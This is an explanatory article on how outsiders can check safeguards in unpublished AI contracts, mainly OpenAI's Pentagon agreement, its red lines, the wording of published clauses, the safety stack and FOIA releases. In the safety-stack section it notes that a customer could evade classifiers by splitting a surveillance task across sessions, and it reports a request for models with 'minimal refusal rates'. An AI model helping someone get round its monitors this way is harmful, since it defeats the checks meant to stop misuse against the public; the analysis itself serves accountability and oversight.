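# How outsiders can check the safeguards AI companies say are in their unpublished contracts

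## What a contract safeguard is and why outsiders cannot read it

AI companies sell access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to businesses, public agencies and armed forces. A contract safeguard is a term in the sales contract that limits what the customer may do with the model. Companies commonly publish a usage policy, which lists what customers agree not to do with the model. Some also announce red lines, which are uses they will not permit under any contract. The best known in military sales are mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The contracts usually stay confidential, so the public hears about safeguards mostly from the companies.

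In September 2026, for example, Nate Evans, a spokesperson for ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, said that the company's restrictions on the US military were "reflected in our signed agreement". He listed them as no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons systems and no high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) included his statement and drew on more than 400 pages of contract papers. The news outlet had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, subject to exemptions. The government had heavily redacted many of the pages. In an amendment dated 27 February 2026, it blacked out an entire section on "System Oversight", where a reader would first look to learn who polices the restrictions.

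Evans may be right on all three counts, but OpenAI has published only some excerpts of the agreement, so outsiders cannot compare his sentence with the full signed text. Oxford technology-policy scholar Brianna Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, called the full scope of OpenAI's safeguards uncertain for that reason.

### Where a restriction can sit

A restriction can be in the main agreement between provider and customer, in a usage policy attached to that agreement, in the separate contract of a firm that resells the model or builds it into a larger product, or in the technical controls the provider runs around the model. Companies tend to speak of "our safeguards" without specifying which of these they mean, and a restriction in one place may be missing from the others.

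In principle, a safeguard is strongest in the main agreement, because both parties sign it. But Jessica Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that such agreements, unlike statutes, bind only the parties who signed them. The parties can also amend them. The US government numbers each amendment, or modification, and a later one can delete terms in the original. A claim about "the contract" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which version the speaker means.

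Usage policies are easier to read than contracts because providers post them online, but providers can also change them easily. OpenAI's public terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, when the company dropped the ban. Outsiders can't tell whether such a change applies to an existing customer, because that depends on the wording of the contract. The contract may adopt the policy as it stood at signing, adopt every later update, or leave the policy out. It may also give its other terms precedence over the policy, which someone reading only the provider's website would not know. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US civilian agencies, did this publicly with a clause on protecting government data in language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. The law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the clause, where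 it applies, takes precedence over any conflicting contractor policy or terms of service.

The problem is worse when another company stands between the developer and the user. An integrator is a firm that builds someone else's model into its own product. Military staff often reach models this way. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) listed an Army workspace powered by the company Ask Sage and data platforms such as Advana and the Maven Smart System among the routes. Anthropic's model Claude runs on classified US networks through Maven, a product of the software company Palantir. Palantir is also the main route by which Anthropic's models reach the British Ministry of Defence, as Rosen notes. In these cases, the user's contract is with the integrator. Tillipman warns that the developer's own agreement with the government may then not settle how soldiers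 use the model in the field, because a separate commercial contract between developer and integrator may carry different rights and remedies.

Government buyers with long supply chains use a standard flow-down clause, which obliges a contractor to repeat certain terms in its subcontracts. The GSA clause has one. A provider's red line has to be passed up from the developer to the final user, and it reaches the user only if each contract in between repeats it. Even the buyer can generally get more information from sellers closer to the original developer, according to an October 2026 Pentagon document quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

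The last place is the safety stack: safety training, classifiers that flag or block requests, monitoring, and control over who has access. The part users notice is a refusal, when the model declines to do what they ask. These controls can block uses that the contract doesn't mention and miss uses that it bans. OpenAI has presented its safety stack as the key constraint in its Pentagon deal, and Tillipman grants that it may be the most meaningful protection available, since it can act at the moment of use while a contract remedy comes afterwards. She also raises a question that nobody has publicly resolved, which is whether the contract or the safety stack prevails if the contract allows every lawful use and the stack blocks one.

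So a spokesperson could truthfully say that the company's usage policy forbids surveillance, even if most of the customer's staff use the model under the integrator's contract, which has no terms on surveillance.

### Standard contracts and other transactions

The effect of a restriction also depends on the legal form of the agreement that contains it. Most US defence purchases use procurement contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for buying, which supplies standard clauses and a framework for disputes. A vendor that objects to an agency's conduct must normally keep performing and bring a claim later under the Contract Disputes Act, usually for money. The government can direct changes and can end the contract for its own convenience. These rules favour the government, but they are public, so an outsider who knows that a contract falls under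 the FAR knows a fair amount about how it works without reading it.

An other transaction agreement is a binding government agreement outside those rules. The Pentagon may use one for research, prototypes, and follow-on production of successful prototypes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) lists the requirements that do not apply to these agreements, including rules on solicitation, publication, competition and pricing. Ethics and national security requirements still apply. Supporters value the form because it lets the department adopt commercial practices and work with firms that do not normally sell to the military, but it is also exempt from rules meant to promote transparency and accountability in contracting. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply either, so the parties have dispute procedures, termination rights and remedies only if they negotiated them,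 as Tillipman explains.

This leaves outsiders with no default text to consult. If the agreement is secret, they cannot find out what happens when the vendor believes the customer has broken it. These agreements are also becoming more common. The Congressional Research Service counted 496 other transaction actions by the Pentagon in fiscal year 2017 and 4,391 in 2022, and MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) describes executive orders and department directives that call for even wider use. Congress does receive quarterly and annual reports on them.

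The best-known AI agreements with the US military appear to be of this kind. On 14 July 2025 CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The ceiling is the most the government may spend, and actual spending can be far lower. The stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of steps with some independence. CDAO's announcement did not state the legal form of the awards or any limit on use. Tillipman describes Anthropic's as a two-year prototype other transaction agreement. k4i's *Buy, Build, or Let the Vendor Decide*, a summary of a report on federal AI buying and a weaker source, puts all four in that category. Each ceiling was also below the $500 million above which, under the limits the Congressional Research Service set out in 2024, a prototype project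 needed notice to Congress and a written finding from department leaders that the work was essential.

The papers The Intercept obtained show some of what the companies sold. All four agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting", to brief the Pentagon on how their models were developing, and to join in tabletop exercises. Later versions added deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

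### The order to allow any lawful use

The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's usage restrictions when it made the award, according to Rosen. Its policy changed six months later, when the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy memo on 9 January. In the memo, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. Such a term lets the customer use the model for anything the law allows, whatever the vendor's own policy. Hegseth added that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman takes this to cover the safety stack as well as the contract, because a model that refuses a lawful order because of its maker's policy is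 constrained. That is a natural reading, but Hegseth did not mention refusals.

In the memo, Hegseth argued mainly for speed. He described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the degree to which a system does what people intend). He wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release. On this view, a vendor's policy was another obstacle, like slow certification and reluctance to share data.

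Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has made a different and better argument. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes him objecting to a single company's control over the rules and policies of the US military. Elected governments, unlike companies, answer for how they wage war. A vendor might also switch a system off in the middle of an operation. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, addresses that risk. It requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated pattern of acting against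 the policy. The memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders responsible for civil liberties, so the administration's position is that limits exist and belong in law and in the chain of command.

Even if one accepts Michael's principle, somebody has to decide what counts as "lawful," because the term is not a fixed list. Tillipman observes that in practice the government is the first and often the only interpreter, while the contractor's remedy may take months or years. She wants Congress and the courts to decide, rather than vendors, and so does not think either side should set its rules through procurement.

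The memo had effects well before its deadline. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth that his department had forced AI companies to renegotiate their contracts, and when Anthropic refused to give up two of its red lines, the government moved to exclude it from federal work. At first, outsiders could not read even the standard wording. The department had not yet released it when a law-firm note on LexBlog described the plan. For civilian purchases, an early GSA draft would have given the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", but the agency had pulled back from it by June 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports.

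### What secrecy protects

Governments and companies give three main grounds for keeping these agreements closed, and each protects something real.

Classification protects missions, capabilities and weaknesses. An adversary who knew which command relied on which model, or which requests the model refused, could plan accordingly. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that US defence bodies with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their AI spending, and that the military's inventories of AI systems are secret. It also reports that Congress and the public often lack basic facts about whether the military's use of these systems complies with the laws of war.

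Companies have trade secrets to protect, such as prices, unreleased products and how their security controls work. Publishing how a classifier detects misuse would also help people evade it. For other transaction research agreements, a provision in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* goes beyond FOIA's ordinary exemptions. For five years, nobody can use FOIA to compel release of the proposals, confidential business plans and confidential technical information that a company submitted to seek the award, but the provision does not list the signed agreement.

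Negotiators also need some privacy. They offer fewer compromises if every draft may become public, and a draft can mislead later readers. In one document released to The Intercept, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told The Intercept (2026) that it had rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. This reason for secrecy weakens once the parties have signed, though less so if the company is still negotiating similar terms with other agencies.

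None of these grounds seems to justify withholding a one-sentence ban that the company has already announced to the press. Secrecy is easier to justify for the definitions, exceptions and monitoring arrangements, since an exception may reveal a mission and a description of the monitoring may reveal how to avoid it. But those parts also determine whether the ban restrains anyone.

### Five questions to ask of a safeguard

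When a company says that its contract forbids a use, an outsider can break the statement into five questions.

1. Does the clause exist? It has to be in the executed version, as amended, and in the contract that covers the users in question.
2. What does it say? A ban on "surveillance" with no definition may cover a great deal or very little, and a word such as "intentionally" can shrink it further.
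3. Who interprets and enforces it? The possibilities include the customer's lawyers, the vendor, an arbitrator and a court, and it matters whether they can act before the use or only after it.
4. Can a breach be seen and stopped? This turns on the provider's visibility, its ability to see how the customer is using the model, and on whether it can then block anything. Visibility can be poor. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used his company's tools in a particular strike on Iran, he replied that he did not know.
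5. Has it changed conduct? A clause that bans what the customer never meant to do changes nothing, and neither does one that the customer ignores. To answer this an outsider needs evidence about the customer's behaviour, which the contract cannot supply.

A clause can exist and be clearly worded but fail on everything else. Suppose a company sells a model to an interior ministry, and both publish this term: "The Ministry shall not use the Model for mass surveillance. Mass surveillance means analysing the private messages of more than 1,000 residents without a separate warrant for each." This is about as plain as contract language gets. But a later, unpublished article gives the ministry's own legal office the final say on what counts as a warrant and leaves the company no remedy except to let the contract expire. The legal office decides that one order signed by the minister, listing 40,000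 names, counts as 40,000 warrants. The model runs on the ministry's servers and sends no logs back, so the company can neither see the searches nor block them. The ministry was already reading the same 40,000 people's messages with older software before it signed the contract, and it continues to read them afterwards.

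## OpenAI and the Pentagon: what the published excerpts say

OpenAI, like the ministry in that example, has published a few terms of a contract and kept the rest unpublished. The contract lets the Pentagon run OpenAI's models on its classified networks. In February and March 2026, the company posted eight sentences from it. Outsiders can compare those sentences with the company's red lines, but they cannot see how the unpublished clauses affect the published ones.

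### Three announcements in four days

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the deal on X on Friday 27 February, hours after Hegseth had moved against Anthropic for refusing to drop two restrictions. Emil Michael had called Altman that Wednesday, and within a day they had a rough framework, according to New York Times reporting cited in Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*. Fortune (2026) reported that the government was willing to put OpenAI's named red lines in the contract. Altman wrote that the department agreed with the company's principles and that it "reflects them in law and policy, and we put them into our agreement", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026). That could mean that the contract adds limits to the law or that it repeats limits the law already contains, and most of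 the later argument has been about which reading is correct.

The next day OpenAI posted *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which contains three red lines, six sentences of contract text and a set of questions and answers. OpenAI said the deal had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments". Many readers wondered why the Pentagon would accept from OpenAI what it had just refused from Anthropic, a question Jake Laperruque, a surveillance specialist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, raised in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026). The timing was a good reason to read OpenAI's clauses closely. By itself, though, it is weak evidence that they were looser than the ones Anthropic wanted, since the department may have objected more to Anthropic's manner, or to the form of its clauses, than to their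 substance.

After users and some OpenAI staff protested, Altman went back to Michael, and on 2 March the company published two more sentences, both on surveillance. OpenAI presented them as an addition to the agreement. But the news site Axios reported in *Scoop* that, according to people familiar with the deal, the parties had agreed on the language without formally signing it. So outsiders could not tell that day whether the signed agreement included the new sentences. Evans said in September that the signed agreement reflects the red lines, but that does not quite settle the question, because he listed the red lines and did not mention the March wording.

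The February text probably had no stronger surveillance clause than the one OpenAI published. A company choosing excerpts to reassure its critics will presumably choose the most reassuring ones. When critics attacked the surveillance excerpt, OpenAI negotiated the language added in March instead of publishing a stronger clause from the existing text.

### The red lines beside the clauses

| Red line | Clause said to carry it | What the clause depends on |
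|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | February: no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". March: no use "intentionally" for "domestic surveillance" | The meaning of those words, and the surveillance laws the clauses cite |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No use to "independently direct autonomous weapons" if "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Whether some other rule requires human control |
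| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of "other high-stakes decisions" for which those rules "require approval by a human decisionmaker" | Whether some other rule requires human approval |

The February excerpt opens by permitting the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to "operational requirements" and to "well-established safety and oversight protocols". This is close to the any-lawful-use term that Hegseth ordered in his January memo. It means the Pentagon may do anything lawful with the model unless another sentence prohibits it.

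The weapons clause does little to restrict the Pentagon. OpenAI's red line is unconditional, but the clause has two conditions. The word "independently" could exempt a system in which the model chooses the target and a person presses the button. The word "requires" limits the ban to cases where law or policy already requires human control, so the clause forbids nothing new. It may still be useful, because if the Pentagon broke its own weapons policy, OpenAI would have a contractual complaint about what would otherwise be an internal Pentagon matter.

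The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same structure but has attracted less attention. OpenAI's example of a forbidden use is a "social credit" system, which scores citizens on their behaviour. The clause forbids such a system only if an existing law, regulation or policy requires a human to approve the score, and OpenAI has not identified such a rule. Even where a rule requires approval, the review may be cursory. Laperruque cites Israel's Lavender targeting system, whose staff spent less than a minute reviewing each target it generated.

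On surveillance, the important word in the February text is "unconstrained", because monitoring under almost any internal rule is constrained in some sense. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) reports that Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told The Verge that such wording is "not a complete prohibition" and gives the company's leaders leeway. In a commentary, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked what the word means "and according to whom".

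The February clause also ends with the phrase "as consistent with these authorities". The authorities are the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches; the National Security Act of 1947; the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978; and Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence gathering. As Laperruque points out, none of them has reliably prevented mass surveillance. The government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under a provision of FISA and treated the programme as lawful.

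### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The only Pentagon policy the excerpts name is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive sets out how the department may build and field autonomous weapon systems, which it defines as systems that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". US policy does not ban weapons that kill without a human decision, though many people believe it does.

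The directive's central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and the Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 revision did not clarify the term. According to *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national security law expert, the US government has called the term flexible and said its meaning can vary with the weapon and the type of warfare.

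The procedural rules are firmer. Weapons must go through rigorous testing under realistic conditions, including against adversaries who adapt, and lawyers must review them. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Emil Michael, who negotiated the OpenAI deal, is currently the under secretary for research and engineering.

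Some weapons don't need this senior review. They include supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking incoming missiles and other objects, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still find possible targets, show them to the operator and rank them. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive itself doesn't cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or anything that is not a weapon system. A language model that drafts a list of targets for officers to approve would probably fall outside the senior review, and perhaps outside the directive.

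The contract's ban applies where policy requires "human control", while the directive's main rule concerns "human judgment". A Pentagon lawyer could argue that control and judgment are different, so the directive never triggers the ban. OpenAI could reply that nobody can exercise judgment over the use of force without some control of it. Both readings are plausible, and the published sentences don't settle which is correct. The contract repeats the directive's testing requirement, but the directive binds the department regardless of the contract.

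### Laws "as they exist today"

The Pentagon can rewrite its own policies, so a ban that depends on them might disappear even if the contract stays the same. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", and that use of its models must meet those standards even if the rules later change. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, made the same argument on LinkedIn, writing that the company had accepted "all lawful uses" but had required the department to define the relevant laws in the contract. If she is right, this may be the most valuable term in the deal, because the contract would be stricter than the law if the law were later loosened.

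The excerpts give this claim little support. Only the reference to Directive 3000.09 has a version date, 25 January 2023. The years 1947 and 1978 are part of the names of two statutes, both of which Congress has amended since, and do not specify a version. The references to "applicable law", "Department policy" and "applicable DoD directives" have no date.

The one date appears in the sentence on testing, while the sentence on human control refers only to undated law, regulation and policy. On the published text, the department could replace the directive with a more permissive one and still owe OpenAI the testing described in the 2023 version, but it would have no remaining obligation on human control.

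Mulligan has said that OpenAI "intended" the lawful-use phrase to mean the law as it stood when the contract was signed. An expert consulted by Astral Codex Ten considered that reading highly unusual, and the publication adds that later clauses do not automatically override the opening permission. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the Pentagon from changing its policies, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026).

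The unpublished text of OpenAI's contract may include a definitions clause that fixes every reference to law and policy at the date of signing. Such a clause could be one sentence long, and publishing it would reveal no military secret. OpenAI has not published one, and outsiders should treat the freeze as unproven until it does.

### A worked example: purchased location data

Phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers sell the records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to obtain a person's location data from a phone company. According to *Understanding AI*, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency decided in an internal memo that the ruling did not require a warrant for data the agency buys. Laperruque notes that no independent court has ruled on such purchases.

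Mulligan told a questioner on X that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to acquire or analyse commercial data at scale, but the government's own account contradicts her. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* cites a declassified 2022 intelligence report that describes the department collecting such data, and a Pentagon letter stating that the DIA's lawyers had approved its purchases. US Special Operations Command has bought location data drawn from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Laperruque calculates that if only 1 per cent of those users were Americans, the military acquired data on the movements of almost a million Americans.

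Suppose an Army command buys a year of location data from phones along a strip of the Mexican border, most of them owned by Americans. It asks the model to infer where each owner sleeps, works and worships, and then to rank the owners by their likely links to foreign smugglers.

Under the February wording, the command could probably go ahead. Its lawyers would adopt the DIA's view that using purchased data is lawful, which brings the work under "all lawful purposes". They might then deny that the records are "private information", since anyone can buy them. Axios read the February text as leaving purchased location and browsing data open to use for this reason. If that failed, the lawyers could cite the fixed area, written purpose and limited period to argue that the monitoring was not "unconstrained". They could also cite the closing phrase, which ties the ban to authorities that, in the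 government's view, permit the work. The command might also meet the requirement of a "defined foreign intelligence purpose", because it is looking for foreign smugglers.

The March wording is much better. It forbids anyone to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the department understands this to cover "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including by buying or using commercial data. Unlike OpenAI's own red line, the clause is not limited to "mass" surveillance, so surveillance of a single American can count. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, called the text "a significant improvement" on surveillance but noted that it did nothing about autonomous weapons (Nolan, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, 2026). Using the model to track one American resident's phone for a month,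 for example, would be hard for the command to reconcile with the new wording.

The original request is a harder case because the command would say that it was looking for smugglers and that the Americans were in the file only because they live near the border. Intelligence lawyers use the term "incidental collection" for gathering data on people who are not the target, even when everyone knows it will happen. Tillipman argues that the word "intentionally" makes compliance depend on how the government describes a task instead of what the task does to people. She thinks the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to cover foreseeable by-products or has procedures for handling them.

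The meaning of "surveillance" is also open to dispute. According to Laperruque, the government has long maintained that it means collecting data, not searching data already collected. The March text expressly mentions the "use" of commercial data, but only as one way that tracking, surveillance or monitoring may happen, so the department could still deny that any of the three had happened. OpenAI has published no definition of these terms. A lawyer might argue, for instance, that tracking means following someone over time, so a single ranked list is not tracking.

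The opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", may simply reinforce the ban by listing laws that support it. Or it may limit the ban to surveillance that those laws forbid, in which case the ban's reach would again depend on the DIA's view of purchased data. Tillipman finds the phrase unclear on its face but favours the second reading, because the rest of the published text also uses existing law to define its limits.

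There are legitimate reasons for some of this hedging. Large foreign datasets often contain Americans' data, and without a word like "intentionally" the military might accidentally breach the contract every day. Michael complained that Anthropic's proposed wording would have stopped defence staff from searching LinkedIn or using public databases for recruitment. A contract could address both concerns by permitting incidental collection and requiring the military to mask or delete the data it gathers about Americans. OpenAI may have such a term but has not published one.

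### The assurance about the NSA

On 2 March OpenAI also announced that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the company's services. Mulligan also named the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Laperruque considers the exclusion meaningful because these agencies are among the most likely to analyse data on Americans in bulk. But OpenAI only described the NSA assurance in its own words, while it quoted the two new surveillance sentences word for word.

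In the post, OpenAI wrote that serving those agencies would require "a new agreement", but Altman wrote on X that it would take "a follow-on modification" to the existing one. A modification may be much easier to arrange, and outsiders may be less likely to hear of it.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel and under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe the provision was in the contract. His view warrants some caution because he co-founded a political fundraising group that Anthropic partly funds, but he also made the practical argument that excluding these agencies would keep OpenAI's models out of urgent intelligence work, including on the war with Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, said that a real restriction of this kind would be in the contract, not in a tweet. Mulligan declined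 to share the wording with a questioner on X and said she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place.

Even a firm clause might have gaps. Laperruque asks whether NSA staff on a joint task force could use the model, and whether an excluded agency could ask another part of the Pentagon to run a search for it. The clause might also cover only this agreement. When OpenAI gave the assurance, it had a separate $3.5 million contract to provide AI training to US Cyber Command, as Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. That contract does not contradict the assurance, because Cyber Command is a military command and not an intelligence agency, although for years one officer led both it and the NSA. Poulson found the contract through a federal procurement record that almost nobody had noticed. Such a record can show that a contract exists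 and how much the government has paid, but not whether NSA staff use the product.

### Who decides what the words mean

These readings matter less if one party gets to choose among them. Tillipman thinks the main difference between the two companies' positions is who makes that choice. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit bans that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI's agreement describes similar limits by reference to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets and, in some cases, writes. She thinks the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's version because it removed the risk that a vendor would switch off a system during an operation, and because it looked like an agreement instead of a constraint.

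This also helps explain why the Pentagon could accept OpenAI's red lines after rejecting Anthropic's. Both companies could announce the same two bans in nearly the same words, but only Anthropic was asking for the power to decide when the military had crossed them. Altman seems willing to leave that decision to the military. He told staff at a company meeting that "you do not get to make operational decisions".

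OpenAI wrote that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract", though it did not expect to need to. Tillipman replies that whether a vendor can end a government contract depends on the type of agreement and what the parties negotiated. OpenAI has published no termination clause, and when Tillipman wrote, it had not said which type of agreement it had signed.

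Her deeper objection would apply even to a generous termination clause. Ending the contract withdraws the technology altogether, which is a drastic response to one forbidden search, and it comes after the search has already happened. She also doubts that the government would give up a tool it needed. The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

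The vague wording makes termination even harder. Before ending the contract, OpenAI would have to learn of the breach and be fairly sure that its reading of "intentionally" or "unconstrained" would prevail. If it was wrong, it might itself be in breach. In March, Rozenshtein saw two unattractive possibilities. Either OpenAI knew that its red lines were empty and wanted public-relations cover, or it understood the contract differently from the Pentagon. The published text is compatible with both, and with a third possibility, that the unpublished clauses are better than the published ones.

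### Cloud, safety stack and cleared staff

OpenAI's best reply to its critics is that they have focused on the wrong part of the deal. Mulligan wrote on LinkedIn that people were treating one usage provision as Americans' only protection against mass surveillance. By her account, the Pentagon had told the company it could build its model and refuse requests however it liked, as long as it did not try to govern military operations through a usage policy. She considers technical controls "often more reliable than contract clauses anyway". She has a point, since such controls can act before a breach instead of after it. OpenAI relies on three practical protections like these.

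**Cloud-only deployment.** OpenAI says it runs the model only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a computer inside a drone. The company argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need the model on board. That conclusion may be nearly right in the short term, but for a different reason. Understanding AI judged in March 2026 that frontier models were too large and slow for such weapons, and poor at spatial reasoning. But Astral Codex Ten points out that a model in the cloud could steer a weapon over a data link, much as a human pilot flies a drone remotely. An unnamed source told The Verge that large cloud systems already do much of the identifying and tracking that precedes a strike. Cloud deployment also does nothing to prevent surveillance, since analysing data on millions of people practically requires a cloud. In principle this is the easiest of the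 protections to check, because an auditor could establish where the model runs. But OpenAI has published no clause requiring cloud deployment, so the public has only the company's description.

**The safety stack.** OpenAI says that it retains "full discretion" over its technical controls (the safety stack), and that it can run and update classifiers to verify independently that nobody crosses the red lines. Outsiders can test only the public products. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. But the military may have a version that behaves differently. The same article describes a contract document that sought "minimal refusal rates", though both parties say it was a rejected draft. Even well-designed controls could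 miss a surveillance programme if the military split the work across many sessions, each with too little context for the model to recognise the programme. To assess the stack, an outsider would need at least a list of what it blocks, results from tests on the deployed version, and a statement of which activity OpenAI can see on a classified network, none of which OpenAI has published.

OpenAI says that engineers with security clearances will help the government use the system and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". It has not said how many there will be, what they can see or whether they can stop anything. The Pentagon has more than two million service members and almost 800,000 civilian employees, so a small team could watch only a fraction of the use. An engineer who noticed a breach might have to expose a classified programme to report it outside the department, risking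 their career and possibly prosecution. Outsiders can confirm part of OpenAI's claim from a contract document dated 27 February, obtained by The Intercept, which has a clause on embedding OpenAI engineers with the military. But the engineers' stated job is to help staff use the system.

Of the three, the safety stack could do the most, but it is also the most likely to conflict with the permission for all lawful purposes. Suppose the model refuses to analyse the Army command's location file and the Pentagon's lawyers insist that the work is legal. OpenAI could argue that its stack is one of the "well-established safety and oversight protocols" to which the permission is subject. The Pentagon could reply that a private classifier updated last week is not well established, and that the same sentence also mentions "operational requirements". None of the eight sentences mentions the safety stack.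 Astral Codex Ten found it strange that OpenAI had not published the part of the agreement guaranteeing its control, and could not see how the red lines would hold unless OpenAI could block some lawful uses.

Pressures outside the contract mostly weaken OpenAI's position. In a January memo, Hegseth called for models without usage constraints that limit lawful military work. Altman told staff he hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. That sounds more like bargaining power than a contractual right, and it would shrink if a rival's model caught up. The White House's June memorandum, which bars material modifications that the government has not approved, may weaken OpenAI's position further. If that rule covers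 classifiers, OpenAI may need the Pentagon's permission to tighten the controls meant to catch misuse by the Pentagon.

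## OpenAI and the Pentagon: what the released records show

OpenAI chose which sentences of its Pentagon contract to publish. The Pentagon has since released documents from the same deal under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The Pentagon had its own reasons for withholding text, so outsiders can use the documents to partly check OpenAI's account. The release has also started a dispute over which text the two sides signed.

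### From request to release

The Intercept sued for the records with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit led by Tyler Whitmer. *Impact Litigation for Safe AI*, the Berkman Klein Center's notice for a talk at Harvard, calls LASST the first impact-litigation nonprofit in its field. Impact litigation is meant to change practice beyond the case itself. The request covered only final, executed contract documents and excluded drafts.

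A FOIA request is a letter describing the records closely enough for the agency's staff to find them. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), sent to the Commerce Department in August, is typical. The group cited the statute and asked for the complete text of a federal framework for reviewing AI models before release, to be delivered within 20 business days. The law gives an agency 20 working days to decide whether it will comply, plus ten more in unusual circumstances, but the records can take much longer to arrive. In *OSD/JS on Scale AI HQ08452290064*, Cox asked the Secretary of Defense's office for the papers on a single AI contract, after the Navy told him the office should have them. The answer was due on 7 January 2025, but the page for his request gives an estimated completion date of 23 April and the status "Awaiting Response".

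A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then sue. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester can usually sue without appealing. The Intercept asked a federal court "to compel compliance" with the Act in its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in June in a separate case against the Department of Homeland Security. In such cases the judge considers the matter afresh, may read the withheld pages in private, and expects the agency to justify withholding them. A lawsuit also lets a reporter ask the Justice Department lawyers representing the agency whether a released document is what it appears to be.

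The pages the Pentagon eventually produced cover its 2025 agreements with all four companies and later amendments. They are fairly informative about what the companies agreed to do. The companies were to forecast the risks of upcoming models, including their own. The Pentagon could give them test datasets, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge research fellow who studies machine learning in war, told The Intercept that the papers cast doubt on the limits the companies say are in their contracts. She pointed out that the companies had signed contracts mentioning work on "autonomous systems" before announcing red lines on autonomous weapons. The papers show a closer partnership than the companies had described. But they are weak evidence against the red lines, because an autonomous system may be an unarmed drone or a program that defends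 a network, and only one of the released contracts covers classified use.

### What the government can black out

FOIA has nine exemptions, and four of them matter most for a military AI contract.

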